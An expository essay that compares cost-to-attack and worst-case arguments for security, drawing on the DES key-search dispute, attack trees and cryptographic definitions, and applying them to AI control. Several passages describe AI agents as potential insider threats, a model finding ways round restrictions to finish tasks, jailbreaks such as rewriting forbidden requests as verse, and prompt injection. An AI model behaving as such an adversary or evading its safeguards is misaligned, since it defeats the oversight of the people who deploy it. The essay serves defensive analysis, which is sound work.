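# Cost-to-attack and worst-case reasoning in arguments about controlling AI systems

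## Two ways to argue that a system is safe

No system that people may want to attack is safe against everything, so whoever relies on one needs an argument that it is safe enough. Two kinds are common. In a cost-to-attack argument, a system is safe enough because attacking it costs more than the expected attackers can or will spend. In a worst-case argument, a system is safe only if it holds against every adversary, or every action, in a stated class. Security engineers, who protect systems like bank networks and websites, mostly reason about cost. Many writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) reason about the worst case, and ask whether a system would hold against the most capable adversary imaginable. The two groups now work on many of the same systems, and they can reach opposite verdicts on the same defence.

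### Accidents and adversaries

Both arguments concern systems that someone or something is trying to defeat. Much of engineering has no such opponent. A bridge designer, for example, plans for wind and rust, which don't target the bridge's weakest points. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use the example of sending a message to show how much an opponent changes. If the only danger is noise on the line, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch reveals the damage. The checksum is useless against a person who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new one for the altered text. The sender then needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that only the sender and the receiver hold.

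Lin and colleagues call protection from unintended harm "safety" and protection from deliberate attack "security". Rescorla (2026) makes the same distinction in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, where safety issues involve no malicious party and security issues involve at least one. A self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic and still be open to remote hacking. Other sources use "safety" more loosely. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a broad review of the risks of AI, counted malicious use under safety. The two arguments above also use "safe" in this looser sense, to cover attacks as well as accidents.

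### Threat models

An adversary, or attacker, is anyone or anything that searches for a way to make a system fail. It is usually a person or an organisation, such as a burglar or a foreign intelligence service, but it can also be software.

A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what must be protected. A homeowner's threat model might describe a lone burglar who wants jewellery and has a crowbar and no more than ten minutes. The crowbar and the ten minutes are a capability bound, which is an assumed or measured limit on what the adversary can do. The homeowner needs this bound to decide what sort of door to buy.

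Official ratings for security cabinets show how a product's design depends on its threat model. According to the US General Services Administration's purchasing guide (GSA, 2026), a Class 6 cabinet, which holds classified papers, must resist 30 man-minutes of covert entry and 20 man-hours of surreptitious entry, but has no requirement for forced entry. (Covert entry leaves traces that only an expert inspection would find; surreptitious entry leaves none even then.) For the Class 5W weapons cabinet, the guide lists only forced entry, at 10 man-minutes. A spy presumably wants to read the papers without anyone knowing and so would avoid sawing open a drawer, whereas a thief who wants rifles does not mind leaving visible damage.

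Defenders rarely face only one opponent. *Make the Adversary Spend More*, a 2026 paper on deceiving intruders, lists the attackers that a computer network may face at the same time: opportunistic scanners, mass-produced malware, human operators, AI-assisted agents, and persistent intruders who return by the same route. A defence that sends the scanners elsewhere may do nothing to stop an intruder who has been in before.

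### Friction and hard barriers

Friction is a defence that makes an attack slow or tedious but not impossible. The cabinet ratings and the commercial safe label TL-30 both measure friction, which is why they are given in minutes or hours. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, engineers test a safe by attacking its door with tools that include power saws and abrasive wheels. They have the manufacturing blueprints and may take a safe apart beforehand. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe. A TL-30 label means that the engineers failed to get through in thirty minutes of this contact time, not that the safe would resist a longer attack.

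A website's version of this is the Captcha, a test meant to let people in and keep automated programs out. According to *Broken Gates* (2026), a study of such tests, their security depends entirely on automated access costing more than the value it yields.

A hard barrier is a defence that more effort alone does not overcome, as long as its assumptions are true. For example, a robber gains nothing by threatening a shop's cashier for longer, assuming the cashier does not know the code to the safe.

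The programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives an example from software. Many websites look up a customer by inserting whatever the customer typed into a database command written in the language SQL. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a fragment of a command instead of a name, and a carelessly built site runs it. Parameterized queries prevent this by keeping the typed text separate, so that the database never treats it as part of the command. Willison calls the protection 100%, provided that the programmer applies it correctly. An attacker who tries a million strange names is then no more likely to get in than one who tries a single name, but one query that the programmer forgot to convert leaves the site open to attack.

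AI has made the distinction more pressing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report on a model from the AI company Anthropic that finds flaws in software and writes working attacks on them. They expect that defences whose value comes "primarily from friction rather than hard barriers" may become considerably weaker, since a model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. One of their examples of a hard barrier is placing the core of an operating system at a random position in memory, so that an attacker cannot tell what to overwrite. They also describe the model getting past this defence by finding a separate flaw that revealed the position. The technique works as a hard barrier only while the position stays secret.

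### The two arguments in full

The exact wording of each argument matters, especially its quantifiers, which are words such as "no" and "every" that determine how much a sentence covers.

**Cost-to-attack:** No expected attacker with budget B will find the attack worth making.

**Worst-case:** No adversary in class A can cause harm above h.

B is the most money, or time and skill, an expected attacker can put into an attack. An attack is worth making, roughly, when the likely gain exceeds what the attacker must put in. A is the set of adversaries the defender commits to withstanding, and h is the most harm the defender will accept, which may be none.

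Both sentences begin with "no", so each makes a claim about every attacker in a group, but the groups are defined differently. "Expected attackers" depends on a claim about the world, that these people exist, have roughly this much money and want roughly these things. Evidence can support that claim or count against it. The defender chooses which adversaries belong to class A and can include one whom nobody has ever met, in which case the argument has to cover that adversary too.

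The cost-to-attack argument also depends on motive, because it concerns attacks that someone "will find worth making", whereas the worst-case argument concerns only what an attacker "can" do. Suppose a gang could break into a system but would lose money by doing so. By the standard of the cost-to-attack argument, the system has succeeded against this gang. But if the gang belongs to class A and could do harm above h, the worst-case argument fails, even if the gang has little interest in trying.

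Harm appears only in the worst-case sentence. The cost-to-attack sentence is about the attacker's potential gain, which can be quite different from the harm to everyone else. For example, someone who steals a few hundred dollars' worth of copper cable may black out a town.

The two arguments therefore fail in different ways. A cost-to-attack argument fails if an unexpected attacker appears, if an attacker is not motivated by money, or if the attack gets cheaper. *Broken Gates* reports that attacks on one product, the bot check Turnstile, have already become cheaper. Attackers' AI agents could pass it with minimal effort, which left little recurring cost to analyse. A worst-case argument fails if the class A contains even one adversary with a method that the defender overlooked. The defender can also define A so narrowly that the argument is sound but proves very little.

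Worst-case reasoning can assume an attacker with limited powers. The TL-30 label supports a worst-case claim about a modest class: even people who know the design will not get in by working with these tools for thirty minutes. A jeweller who buys the safe can combine this with a cost-to-attack argument that no burglar on her street will think thirty noisy minutes worth the risk. AI-risk writers and security engineers differ largely in the size of the class A they consider, and "worst case" means different things depending on how A is defined.

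### Three roles for AI

AI can be the target of an attack, the attacker's tool, or the attacker, and writers can easily switch between these roles partway through an argument without noticing.

An AI model is valuable property that an attacker might steal. Its weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that it uses to turn an input into an output, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. Rescorla puts the cost of the initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, but a copy costs almost nothing to make. Developers of closed models keep the weights secret and let customers use the model over the internet, while developers of open models publish the weights and cannot take them back. In the stolen-weights scenario, the AI takes no action and is only the property being stolen.

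A human attacker who uses AI as a tool can do more, and at a different cost, but still has human motives and a human fear of prison. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers with no formal security training who asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published two months before that account, judged that AI had so far mostly sped up or scaled existing methods of attack, with few new ones. Even without new methods, these changes are enough to undermine a safety argument based on the cost of an attack.

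The AI may also be the attacker. An AI agent is a system that takes actions on its own, such as running commands or sending email, until it reaches a goal someone has set. It could use its access against the people who granted it. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in the talk *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (2025) that developers should treat such systems as potential insider threats, much as they would an employee who might be a spy.

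Whether any current model has harmful aims of its own is a separate question. According to Transformer's April 2026 news report *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the worrying behaviour it had seen in Mythos Preview came from attempts to finish an assigned task by unwanted means, not from an unrelated hidden goal. This is reassuring about the model's motives but less so for whoever maintains the restrictions, because an agent that looks for a way round a restriction to finish its work is still searching for a way to make the restriction fail, so it meets the definition of an adversary.

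AI in this role is also hard to classify as a safety problem or a security problem. Rescorla counts misbehaviour without a malicious human as a safety problem, even when an AI tries to take over the world. Shlegeris uses methods from security. Both have a point, because the misbehaviour may begin as an accident of training, but a system that searches for weaknesses requires a stronger defence than a checksum, which is designed to catch accidental errors.

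### Three cases and a limit

Three cases, one for each role, put both arguments to the test.

In the first case, a criminal group tries to steal the weights of a closed model, to sell them or to run the model without restrictions. Like ordinary burglars, the group has a finite budget and could target other companies instead, so the defender can at least try to estimate B.

The second is a person who misuses a public model, for example to get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers have two main kinds of misuse safeguard, meaning a measure that stops people from using an AI model to cause harm. They train the model to refuse, and they add filters that check requests and replies. Users look for wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past these safeguards, and Rescorla cites work in which rewriting a forbidden request as verse defeated a variety of models. Rescorla concludes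 that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical, in part because they can move to an open model and remove its refusals. Most users of a public model are harmless, a few attack it clumsily and a very few skilfully, and the developer has to use one defence for all of them.

The third case is an AI agent that works inside a company, has access to code and confidential files, and may have harmful aims. AI control is research on keeping AI systems safe to use even if they are trying to cause harm. The adversary here may not exist, since the agent may be well behaved. The company has already let the agent in and wants to keep it because its work is useful. A dollar budget is also a poor measure of what the agent can attempt, because it does not pay for its attempts with its own money. Rescorla describes current best practice for agents as assuming that the model will misbehave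 and limiting the damage it can do. This is closer to the worst-case argument, but it does not specify how capable a model to assume.

The limiting case is a hypothetical superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly everything. It resembles the agent in the company, but with no bound on its capability. Nobody can put a number on B for such an adversary, and class A grows to include methods that no human has thought of. Hardly any defence passes a test against it. Much of the disagreement is about how much this should count against a defence meant for the criminal group, the misuser or today's agents.

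### Ninety-three out of a hundred

Suppose that a defence for an AI system stops 93 of the 100 attacks that its developer tries on it.

An expert in web security may well call a defence that stops 93% of attacks worthless. Willison writes that whenever he discusses prompt injection online, somebody argues that a measure which works 99% of the time is still worthwhile, since no security fix is perfect. (Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an AI system reads, such as an email, contains instructions that the system then follows.) He replies that if defences against SQL injection were only 99% effective, nothing people do online with SQL databases would be safe. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he writes that the 95% catch rate some products claim is "very much a failing grade" in web application security.

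A second expert, who monitors AI agents inside a company, reads the same test result and wants the defence running by Monday. She doesn't object to how the developer ran the test and, like her colleague, she knows that seven attacks got through.

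## Raising the attacker's cost

The expert who wants the defence running by Monday is thinking about the 93 attacks that failed. If the attacker loses a lot with each failure, a 7% chance of success may be too low to make the attack worth trying. Her colleague in web security is used to attackers who lose nothing when they fail and just send another request. A cost-to-attack argument can support either expert, depending on what the attacker stands to gain and lose.

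### What the argument assumes about attackers

The argument has four premises: attackers want something, have limited means, can estimate the price of an attack and have other targets.

An attacker who wants something has a reason to stop when getting it would take more than it is worth. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, assume that thieves will not stage attacks on which they expect to lose money. Attackers with limited means also cannot carry out some attacks that would be profitable. A street gang cannot hire fifty engineers for a year, whatever the vault contains, but an intelligence agency can. This difference is one reason security standards sort attackers into tiers.

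Deterrence also requires the attacker to know roughly how hard the attack is. A burglar who thinks a safe takes ten minutes to open will try it even if it takes two days. He will leave with nothing, but the owner will still have to replace the door.

If there are easier targets nearby, a defender doesn't need to make every attack unprofitable, only less attractive than attacking the neighbours. Schechter and Smith add that a thief who robs one victim after another may go to prison or lose his means of entry before he reaches the end of his list, so targets near the end are less likely to be robbed.

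### When an attack is worth making

These premises lead to a simple condition. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the attacker's gain if it does, and c the cost of trying. Let L be the further loss from a failed attempt, such as a fine or a prison sentence expressed in dollars. The attacker pays c whatever happens, gains V with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. The expected profit is pV − (1 − p)L − c, which is above zero when

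**pV > c + (1 − p)L**

For the defence that stops 93 attacks in 100, p is 0.07. Suppose success is worth $1 million and an attempt costs $10,000. The left side is then $70,000. If failure costs nothing more (L = 0), the right side is $10,000, and the attacker can expect to make $60,000. If failure costs another $100,000, the right side is $10,000 plus $93,000, and the attacker can expect to lose $33,000, even though the defence stops the same share of attacks.

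An attack breaks even when its success rate p is (c + L)/(V + L). With these figures, that rate is 1% when L is zero and 10% when L is $100,000. A defence would therefore have to stop 99% of attacks to deter someone who risks nothing, but only 90% to deter someone who risks $100,000. A defence that stops 93% would deter the second attacker but not the first, so the two experts could reach opposite conclusions even if they disagreed only about L.

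The condition covers a single attempt, and an attacker who loses nothing by failing may well try again. It also leaves out other targets. Someone who could make $80,000 elsewhere for the same effort has no reason to attack this target for $60,000.

Schechter and Smith use a similar formula for thieves and trace it to the economist Gary Becker, whose model of crime compares the gain with the punishment multiplied by the chance of conviction. In their version, the penalty does not depend on the theft failing, because a thief may succeed and still be prosecuted.

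### Putting a price on a break-in

Of the four quantities, locks, ciphers and filters most obviously raise c, the attacker's cost, which engineers have tried to measure for half a century. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder adopted from physical security the principle of comparing the cost of getting round a protection with a potential attacker's resources. Engineers commonly call this cost the work factor. For example, a four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Typing them all at a terminal would take weeks, but a computer that tries a million a second would need less than half a second.

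Saltzer and Schroeder nevertheless thought that the work factor principle suited computers only imperfectly. The work factor is easy to calculate for friction, which gives way to systematic attempts, but many protections are hard barriers. To get past one, an attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a mistake in the program, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

An attacker can usually get into a system in more than one way. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) proposed a method for calculating the cost of an attack from the costs of these options. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and branches into the ways of reaching it. To open a safe, for example, an attacker could pick the lock, cut through the door, learn the combination or arrange for a faulty installation. The goal costs as much as the cheapest branch when the branches are alternatives,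 and as much as all the steps combined when the attacker needs every one.

In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would have to be $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten that person instead. Raising the necessary bribe from $60,000 to $80,000 adds no protection against an attacker who is willing to use threats.

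*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines the cost to break a whole product as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it, and proposes measuring this with rewards. If a tester sells you a working attack for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same sum, so the cost to break is at most $5,000. A company that wants to show that its own product is stronger offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking the product costs at least the reward.

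The upper limit on the cost of an attack is much firmer than the lower one, because a purchased attack proves that somebody could produce it at that price. An unclaimed reward is evidence only about people who would rather have the reward than use the flaw, and that may not include an intelligence agency. Schechter's reason for measuring the cost at all was that "Omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do."

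Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security Is Hard* that systems often stay weak because the people who could protect them do not bear the loss when the systems fail. A company may have no reason to raise c even if it could do so cheaply. *Economics of Information Security*, which Anderson wrote with Schneier, adds that many of the quantities in such calculations are hard to determine and change rapidly.

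### The price of a DES key

A dispute from the 1970s shows how much can depend on one of these estimates. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher, a method of scrambling messages with a secret key. IBM designed it, and the US government adopted it in November 1976 for its unclassified data. A DES key has 56 binary digits, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. An attacker who has one message in both plain and scrambled form can try keys until one turns the plain form into the scrambled one. This search will eventually succeed, so the key's length is a form of friction that only slows the attacker.

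Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, thought there was too little of it. In August 1976 Diffie presented their paper at a workshop of the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the agency in charge of the standard. According to Meissner (1976), *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, they proposed a machine with a million chips, each testing a key every microsecond. It would try every key in 20 hours and find the right one in 10 hours on average. They put its price at $20 million, or about $5,000 per key, and warned that falling computing costs might bring the cost per key down to perhaps $50 within ten years. Clayton gives much the same figure for the version they published in 1977, $20 million for a machine that recovers one key a day.

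The workshop's engineers priced a very similar machine at $72 million. They did not expect it before 1990 and gave it a 10 to 20% chance of success. Most of the gap between their estimate and Diffie and Hellman's came from the price of chips. Diffie and Hellman assumed about $10 each and the engineers $50, a difference of $40 million for a million chips.

*Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) describes a second workshop in September, where the argument continued. Walter Tuchman of IBM put the cost at ten times the Stanford figure and did not believe anyone would build the machine. Hellman answered that the computer time needed for a calculation was falling tenfold every five years.

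Ruth Davis, who directed the computer institute at the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), gave the official reply in February 1977. She wrote in the NBS's *Computer Security and the Data Encryption Standard* that the machine would cost over $70 million, be 256 feet long and draw millions of watts, and that anyone who attempted it would very probably fail. She also reported that both workshops had found DES satisfactory for the next ten to fifteen years.

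Davis's figure was the price of a machine that could find any key within a day. Meissner also lists a slower design, which the engineers thought could be ready in 1982 for $13.5 million, with a 60% chance of success. It was cheaper than the machine Diffie and Hellman had in mind, but it would need up to three months per key. That is too slow for interfering with current bank transfers but fast enough for reading old diplomatic or commercial files.

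The two sides also calculated the cost differently. Officials compared the price of the whole machine with what an attacker might gain, while Diffie and Hellman spread that price over all the keys the machine would find. Their figure of $5,000 per key implies about 4,000 keys, which would take four and a half years of continuous running to find. Nobody would spend $20 million to steal $1 million once, but $5,000 is little to spend on the same theft if the machine already exists.

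A disagreement about the threat model lay behind the prices. Seymour Jeffery of the NBS thought 56 digits were adequate against any threat of less than $50 million. Robert Morris of Bell Labs considered DES secure against attackers with purely economic motives, but not against those with political or military aims. Diffie had told the first workshop that he worried about the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, which could have such a machine built through its own channels. A business could accept Jeffery's and Morris's judgements and still have no answer to Diffie's concern about the NSA.

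Cheaper designs followed. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) described a $1 million machine that used only mature technology and would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had a working machine that cost less than $250,000. The *DES Key Search Project* page lists Cryptography Research and Advanced Wireless Technologies as the group's partners. The machine found the key to a public contest message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of all the keys.

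| Machine | Price | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's proposal, 1976 | $20 million | 10 hours on average |
| Workshop's slower design, for 1982 | $13.5 million | 3 months at most |
| Workshop's faster design, for 1990 | $72 million | 20 hours at most |
| Wiener's design, 1994 | $1 million | 3.5 hours on average |
| EFF's machine, 1998 | under $250,000 | 56 hours for the contest key |

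Diffie and Hellman were right about the method and right that its price would fall a long way, but it fell more slowly than they feared. If Wiener's machine had run for the same four and a half years, each key would have cost about $90. The EFF's machine, which needed four or five days for an average key, would have cost about $700 per key. Both figures are far below $5,000, but neither reached the $50 that Diffie and Hellman feared for 1986. It is unknown whether anyone could have built Diffie and Hellman's machine for $20 million in 1976, since nobody is known to have tried.

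The officials' forecast did not fail outright either. Fifteen years from 1977 is 1992, and no key-search machine was publicly known before then, though an intelligence agency that had one would probably have kept it secret. But the government renewed the standard in 1993, and many organisations had built DES into their equipment. In his foreword to the EFF's book about its machine, Diffie (1998) expected people to keep using DES for decades because they had invested so much in it. Stored messages were also at risk, because someone who copied an encrypted file in 1977 could wait until the search became affordable. The cost estimate therefore had to hold for as long as the file needed to stay secret.

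Diffie and Hellman wanted a key of 128 to 256 binary digits. Each additional digit doubles the search, so at 128 digits the search they had priced at $5,000 would cost about 24 trillion trillion dollars. Even if costs fell tenfold every five years, as Hellman expected, the price would take more than a century to return to $5,000. The defender's extra cost would have been modest by comparison. Diffie said that only about a fifth of the circuitry depended on the key, although chip makers at the workshop expected a longer one to delay production by a year or two. Few other defences raise the attacker's cost so much for so little money. With enough digits, key length is in practice a hard barrier, provided nobody finds a shortcut.

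### Attackers who do not want money

Morris's remark about political and military aims concerns the premise that attackers want something with a price. Schneier points out that organised criminals may be willing to go to prison and terrorists to die. According to Schechter and Smith, terrorists benefit from the damage itself, even if they can't carry anything away, and are likely to believe that they have less to lose if the police catch them. For such attackers, the defender can hardly estimate V in the condition above, and L shrinks towards zero.

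Even a group that would give anything to black out a city cannot carry out an attack that costs more than it can raise. Against such a group, the defender has to compare c with what the group can spend rather than with what it would earn. This test is more demanding because the group would attack even at a loss.

Some attackers without a profit motive are easier to stop than a thief. Schneier's example is a bored graduate student who studies a system's security for its own sake and is unlikely to bribe or blackmail anyone.

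### One flaw, many victims

Other targets can also make an attack worthwhile. Schechter gives the example of a system that protects $100 and that nobody can break for less than $1,000. He notes in a footnote that this system is safe only if the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Attackers often can when thousands of organisations use the same software, because every copy has the same flaws.

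Schechter and Smith work out what such a flaw is worth to a thief. Suppose each theft brings in $50,000 on average, after allowing for failures and punishment, and each use of the flaw carries a 5% risk that defenders will discover and repair it. The thief can expect to use it 1/0.05 = 20 times, so the flaw is worth $1 million. A victim with only $50,000 to lose may therefore be attacked even if finding a way in costs $200,000. If defenders double the chance of discovery to 10%, the value of the flaw halves. Schechter and Smith want victims to share what they learn about attacks because one organisation's report makes the flaw less valuable against everyone.

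A thief can also automate the attack and rob everyone at once, before a repair is available. The main deterrent is then the risk added by each further victim. If each victim adds one percentage point to the risk of losing all the loot, a thief who attacks n equally rich victims can expect (1 − 0.01n) × n times the loot from one of them. The thief does best by attacking 50 victims, with an expected haul of 25 times the loot from one. If the victims use different defences, so that each adds five percentage points, the best number falls to ten and the expected haul to five times the loot from one. If they all use the same alarm, a thief who has got past it once takes on very little extra risk with each further victim.

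### Routes that nobody has priced

Any estimate of c covers only the attacks that somebody has thought of. If an attack tree is missing a branch, the estimate for the whole system can be too high, and Schneier concedes that there is always a chance of having forgotten one. He recommends giving the tree to other people, over several months if necessary, so they can add what the first analyst missed.

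Anderson's 2001 paper explains why more effort does not easily close this gap. An attacker needs only one flaw, and the defender has to find that same flaw first. Suppose a product has 10,000 flaws, equally hard to find. A defender who finds and repairs 1,000 of them has done a thousand times as much work as an attacker who finds one, yet there is still a 90% chance that the attacker's flaw remains open.

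The missing route may have little to do with the part of the system that everyone is discussing. Schneier's tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email, includes recording what the user types and photographing the screen. Either is much easier than breaking the cipher, so a longer key would hardly slow the attacker. Joseph Eachus of Honeywell had made a similar point at the second DES workshop, saying that bribery and theft give an adversary a better return than mathematical analysis. This was a good argument for the officials, because a $5,000 search for the key is not the weakest point if a clerk will sell it for $2,000. It is a weaker defence of a short key in an organisation that guards its keys well.

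People's greatest fear about DES was a trap door, a deliberate weakness known only to the designers. IBM had kept some of its design principles secret at the NSA's request, and several people at the workshop suspected that these might conceal one, but none turned up. Researchers later found mathematical attacks on the cipher, but these needed impractically large amounts of text, and in 1994 Wiener still considered trying every key the most practical attack. The critics' simplest objection, that computers would get cheaper, proved to be the one that mattered. AI is now making other kinds of attack cheaper.

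### Claims that nobody can refute

Hidden routes also make it hard to settle arguments about security by observation. Cormac Herley of Microsoft examined this problem in a 2016 paper, *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a system that goes a year without a break-in could still be broken into the next day.

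The claim that a system is insecure unless its users change their passwords every month, for example, can't be refuted even if it is false. Refuting it would require finding a secure system whose users keep their old passwords, and nobody can observe that such a system is secure. According to Herley, security advice therefore tends to accumulate. A new attack, even an imagined one, is a reason to add a measure, but no possible observation could justify dropping one. Defenders also have no systematic way to decide which of the supposedly necessary measures matter most.

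A more specific prediction avoids the difficulty. Anyone can check the claim "Users who keep their old passwords will lose money within a year", and it is probably false for most users. If "will" is changed to "could", the claim might still be true even if no user lost money.

Worst-case arguments are mostly about what an adversary could do, so Herley's point applies to them directly. If class A includes attackers with methods that no one has thought of, a critic can always claim that one of them would succeed, and no number of failed attacks will disprove it. If A contains only people who can test a billion keys a second, or who have thirty minutes and a power saw, a calculation or a trial can settle the question. A warning about the wider class may still be true; Diffie and Hellman, for example, were describing a machine that nobody had seen.

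A cost-to-attack argument is easier to refute. One profitable attack by an expected attacker is enough, as is a tester selling a flaw for less than the claimed cost of an attack. A year without either does not show that the argument is right, because the claim that an attack costs at least c covers every route, including those nobody has found. No experiment could have confirmed the officials' $70 million figure in 1977, though anyone with a cheaper working machine could have refuted it.

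## What "worst case" can mean

Few worst-case arguments are as open-ended as the claims Herley complained about. Most assume the worst about some things and set limits on others.

### Strategy, capability, intent and facts

A pharmacist who keeps opioids in a locked cabinet can assume the worst about four things. The first is a thief's strategy, meaning what he does with the means he has, such as picking the lock, unscrewing the hinges or hiding in the shop until closing time. The second is his capability, which covers his tools, skill, time and inside knowledge. The third is his intent. Most thieves want something to sell, but someone with a grudge might be content to set fire to the cabinet. The fourth is facts about the world that she doesn't know, such as whether her lock came from a faulty batch or whether the alarm company answers the phone at three in the morning.

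The TL-30 safe test assumes a worst-case attack strategy and gives the engineers ample inside knowledge, but it limits their tools and time. The buyer also has to trust that the safe in the shop is built like the one tested.

Assuming the worst is easiest to justify for the attacker's strategy, because an attacker can choose it after looking at the defence. If five of the cabinet's six screws are sound, the thief goes for the sixth. But whether a pharmacist gets a faulty lock doesn't depend on how much she has to lose, so an ordinary probability describes her risk well. That changes if the fault becomes public, because thieves can then look for shops that bought from the faulty batch.

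### Any method, within a budget

Cryptographers state their assumptions about attackers unusually precisely. One of the oldest is Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Under it, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This assumes the maximum for one of the attacker's capabilities, knowledge of the design. The principle is practical because an army can change a key overnight, but if its security depends on keeping a machine's design secret, it has to replace every machine once the enemy captures one.

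Kerckhoffs's principle puts no figure on the enemy's computing power. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof that some ciphers are secure even if that power is unlimited. The standard example is the one-time pad. Suppose the message is a four-letter word, and the key is four random numbers from 0 to 25 that tell the sender how far to shift each letter through the alphabet. An eavesdropper intercepts QKZM. One key turns this into SELL, another into HOLD and another into WAIT, and all 456,976 keys are equally likely. Someone who tries every key ends up with a list of every possible four-letter string and no way to tell which one the sender meant. Shannon called this perfect secrecy. For every message m and every intercepted text c,

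**P(m | c) = P(m)**

so the eavesdropper's estimate of what the message is stays the same after the interception.

Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so two banks would have to secretly exchange, in advance, as much random key as they would ever send in messages, and never use any of it twice. Even then, the key only stops an attacker from reading the messages. If the pad shifts digits in the same way as letters, an attacker who knows that the amount in a payment order starts with a 1 can shift the scrambled digit by eight and turn the 1 into a 9 without learning the key. Unlimited computing power is therefore an extreme assumption about only one capability, and it doesn't cover the ability to alter messages.

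Most ciphers use a short key many times, so they can't offer perfect secrecy. The number of keys alone is a poor guide to how safe they are. A newspaper cryptogram, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. A machine that tested a million a second would need some six trillion years on average to find the right one. Hobbyists solve these puzzles quickly by using letter frequencies, starting with E, the most common letter in English. The six trillion years applies only to testing keys one by one, which is a poor strategy. Shannon therefore described the designer's task as making the enemy's easiest method, published or not, as laborious as possible.

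The modern definition does this with two numbers. A cipher is (t, ε)-secure if every algorithm that runs for at most t steps breaks it with probability at most ε. Breaking a cipher needs its own definition. It often means telling which of two messages the sender encrypted, in which case ε limits the attacker's edge over guessing. If t = 2¹²⁰ and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, an attacker who had carried out 2⁶⁰ steps every second since the Big Bang would still be within the step limit, and would have an edge of less than one in a trillion.

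The word "every" covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet, so the definition assumes the worst about an attacker's strategy. It doesn't cover an attacker who runs for longer than t. Cryptographers therefore need a separate, cost-based argument that no likely attacker is capable of running that long. Like the argument over DES, it depends on what a step costs and who can pay. For example, an attacker who could afford one hour of Diffie and Hellman's 20-hour search would have had a 5% chance of finding the key.

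The worst case in cryptography also depends on unproven assumptions. A security proof usually shows that anyone who breaks the cipher could also solve some mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, that mathematicians believe can't be solved quickly. If someone finds a fast method, the proof is still correct but no longer shows that the cipher is secure. Few ciphers in everyday use would be secure under the worst assumption, which is that a fast method exists and an enemy already has it.

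### Cheats who fear exposure

Cryptographers usually assume the worst about intent as well, and count every attack possible within the budget. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell proposed relaxing this assumption for secure computation, in which several parties calculate something together without showing each other their data. For instance, two companies might want to know which of them bid higher while keeping both bids secret.

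Protocols for this had mostly assumed one of two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the instructions but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, while a malicious one may do anything. Aumann and Lindell thought that assuming a semi-honest adversary was too weak for many settings, and that protecting against a malicious one was "excessive and expensive". Their covert adversary is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught, which they thought fairly described much business and diplomacy.

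In the two-party protocol, one company prepares a scrambled version of the calculation and the other runs it. A dishonest company could scramble a different calculation, one that reveals the other's bid. The company preparing the calculation therefore has to send two versions, and the other opens one at random to check it. If one version has been doctored, the check has a 50% chance of catching it. With ten versions, nine of which are opened, the chance is 90%. In its most efficient form, the protocol takes only about twice the work of one that assumes semi-honest parties.

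Aumann and Lindell still make their guarantee for every adversary with realistic computing power. Whoever cheats, by whatever method, runs at least the stated risk of exposure. A company relies on the limit on intent when it concludes that this risk will make its partner behave. By the break-even condition for attacks, if cheating itself costs nothing, a 50% risk deters a partner who would lose more from exposure than it would gain from cheating, and a 90% risk deters one who would lose more than a ninth of that gain. A partner close to bankruptcy might not care about exposure at either level of risk.

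### A model in the adversary's hands

Defences for AI agents can divide up their assumptions in the same way. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, developed at J.P. Morgan, for agents that handle private records. In one example, an agent has to send the salary of an employee, Aron, to his manager, Alice, but it confuses him with an Aaron in another team and fetches the wrong record. Ordinarily Alice would see a stranger's salary. In AgentCrypt, conventional software around the model, which the paper calls a wrapper, encrypts each record so that only people entitled to it can read it. Alice gets the wrong record but can't open it.

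A language model picks its words partly at random. The security definition lets an adversary choose the random numbers, and so in effect dictate what the model writes. The system meets the definition only if no one could then learn anything the rules forbid, so how often the model makes mistakes doesn't matter.

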